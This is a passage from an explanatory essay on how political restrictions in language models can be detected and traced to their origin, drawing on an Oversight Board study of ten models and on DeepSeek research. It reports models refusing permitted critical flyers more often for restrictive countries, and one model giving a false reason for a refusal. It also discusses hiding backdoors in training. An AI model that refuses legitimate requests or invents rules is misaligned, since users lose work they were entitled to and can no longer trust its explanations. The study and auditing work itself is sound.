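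The table exaggerates the gap between R1 and V3, since any other model would look more open on questions chosen because R1 failed them. But in a separate test with 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects, R1 withheld every answer on 66 of the subjects. DeepSeek therefore probably added much of the restriction during the training that turned V3 into R1. Naseh and colleagues also suspect that choices made in training caused it, but they couldn't see the training data.

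DeepSeek's 800,000 samples probably contained few stock answers of this kind, since 30 examples among 1,030 were enough to teach a restriction, yet the distilled models had low rates. The company might have removed such answers on purpose, or the samples might have included few political questions.

Outsiders can't make this comparison for closed models, and Lin notes that the boundary between such a model and its filters is hard to observe.

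### The Oversight Board's test of ten models

*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a July 2026 study by the Oversight Board, ran into this problem. It tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about content on its platforms. Meta finances it through a trust but had no role in the research.

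The Board chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each place, it picked four leaders or institutions. It then sent every model seven requests about each leader or institution, repeating each request five times. Technical errors reduced the planned 14,000 responses to 13,524. The requests were in English and came from an internet address in Australia, where none of the restrictive laws apply.

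| Request | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Critical protest flyer or satirical limerick | 14% | 34% |
| Yes-or-no political opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Justification of violence, or a limerick depicting or endorsing it | 94% | 92% |

The gap in the first row is unlikely to be due to chance. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places. The plausible range was wide, from 2.75 to 27.1, probably because the study included only ten places. The Board also counted some written replies as refusals, such as a limerick that did not criticise its target. A user might not recognise such a reply as a refusal.

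A separate filter is one possible explanation. The Board reached the models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services and switched off the extra filters those companies offer. It received no error codes for blocked content, so a cloud provider's filter is an unlikely cause. However, the Board could not switch off any undisclosed step that a developer had built into its own service.

A filter that blocked the names of certain leaders would have affected requests for opinions as well as flyers, but the refusal rates for opinions were equal. When asked repeatedly for a flyer criticising President Erdoğan of Turkey, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four times and made one the fifth time. A fixed filter that read only the request would have treated all five requests alike. The variation fits a model that picks its words partly at random, but an output filter could also vary because it would read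 a different draft each time.

The refusals often came with reasons, but the Board warns that such reasons are unreliable. One of Sonnet's refusals about Erdoğan included the claim that its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". But Sonnet made all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles III, so as far as the Board could tell, the rule did not exist.

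Ordinary safety training could explain part of the gap without any political motive. In some of these countries, people can be imprisoned for writing a protest flyer, and a model that has learned to avoid endangering people might refuse for that reason. When models advised against protesting in restrictive places, 57 percent of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12 percent for permissive places. But the requests came from Australia, so this caution would have been misplaced if the user planned to protest there.

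Training data is another innocent explanation. Where laws punish criticism of a king, people publish less of it, and a model may learn from what remains. According to the Associated Press's *AI Chatbots at Risk of Spreading Government Restrictions on Speech* (2026), researchers at American universities found a related effect in a study published in *Nature* in May. When asked whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT said in English that it wasn't generally considered one, but in Chinese that this depended on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots.

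The Board could not determine the cause. It suggests that weak associations in the training data explain some of the differences, and that later training meant to shape the model's behaviour probably explains the more consistent ones. Deliberate restrictions are also possible.

Some of this uncertainty would be easy to remove. Three of the ten models, DeepSeek's two and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, have public weights. Llama refused all five requests for flyers about Xi Jinping and all five about the king of Thailand. Anyone with enough hardware could send the same requests to a private copy. If it also refused, Meta's weights would be enough to explain the refusals, and investigators could then examine how Meta trained them. For the seven closed models, only the developers could arrange such a test.

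### Evidence about training

A training record that the developer couldn't rewrite later, such as PAL\*M's signed statements, would support the origin claim most directly. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss verified training as a defence against backdoors. They also show that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training, so someone else would have to supply those numbers or help generate them.

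They also point out that verification works best when the customer specifies the training method and the provider supplies only the computing power. It is harder when the provider also contributes the expertise, because the customer then has no agreed method to check the training against. Users of a commercial chatbot are in that position. A signed record could show that the company followed its own training method, but someone would still have to judge whether that method matched the public description.

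The auditor would then have to read the data, and random samples could easily miss a small restriction. If a million training records included 30 about Taiwan, a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 74 percent chance of missing all of them. Nobody has shown that 30 examples would have much effect in so large a set, but the auditor should search by subject anyway.

Even if she found examples of refused protest flyers, she might not know why they were there. The developer might have wanted to protect users, a government might have asked for them, or contractors might have added them out of habit. She would need the written instructions behind the examples and any correspondence with governments. The Board recommends that companies publish how they respond to government requests at every stage, from training to deployment, and tell users when a request has influenced an answer.

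A developer could produce stronger evidence of the cause by training the model twice, once with the suspicious examples and once without them. Naseh and colleagues did this on a small scale with their Taiwan examples. Retraining a large commercial model from scratch would cost far too much, but the developer could repeat only the last stage from a saved copy. Even without retraining, an auditor could send the same flyer requests to the saved copy from each stage, find out when the refusals began, and concentrate on the data from that stage.

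An easier check, which needs no special access, is to compare the deployed model's responses with a developer's published rules of behaviour. If the developer says its model treats all political leaders alike, testers can send pairs of requests that differ only in the leader's name. A consistent difference in the responses would count against the developer's description. Matching responses would be weaker evidence that the behaviour comes from training, because a separate filter that applied the published rule would pass the same test.

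### Whether the origin matters to users

Some users may not care where a refusal comes from. The Oversight Board argues in *An Export We Don’t Want*, a commentary on its own study, that something concerning is happening "no matter the causes". A person in Brisbane who wants a flyer about Saudi Arabia goes without it whether the refusal comes from a filter, safety training or the newspapers in the training data. To decide whether to use another model, she needs to know only what this one withholds, which the behaviour claim covers.

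But the origin affects what she can expect next and how the problem might be fixed. An operator can quickly remove a separate filter or extend it to another subject, while a restriction in the weights can affect every product that other companies build on the model. A public test like the Board's may be enough to get a restriction corrected if the developer caused it by accident, but publicity may achieve much less if the developer agreed to it at a government's request.

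The origin can also matter in law. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) contrasts the Board's findings with a policy that the US Federal Trade Commission proposed in the same month. The Commission was concerned that companies might "surreptitiously" train models to give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions. To prove this, an investigator would need evidence of what the company did and why, which a refusal rate of 34 percent could not provide.
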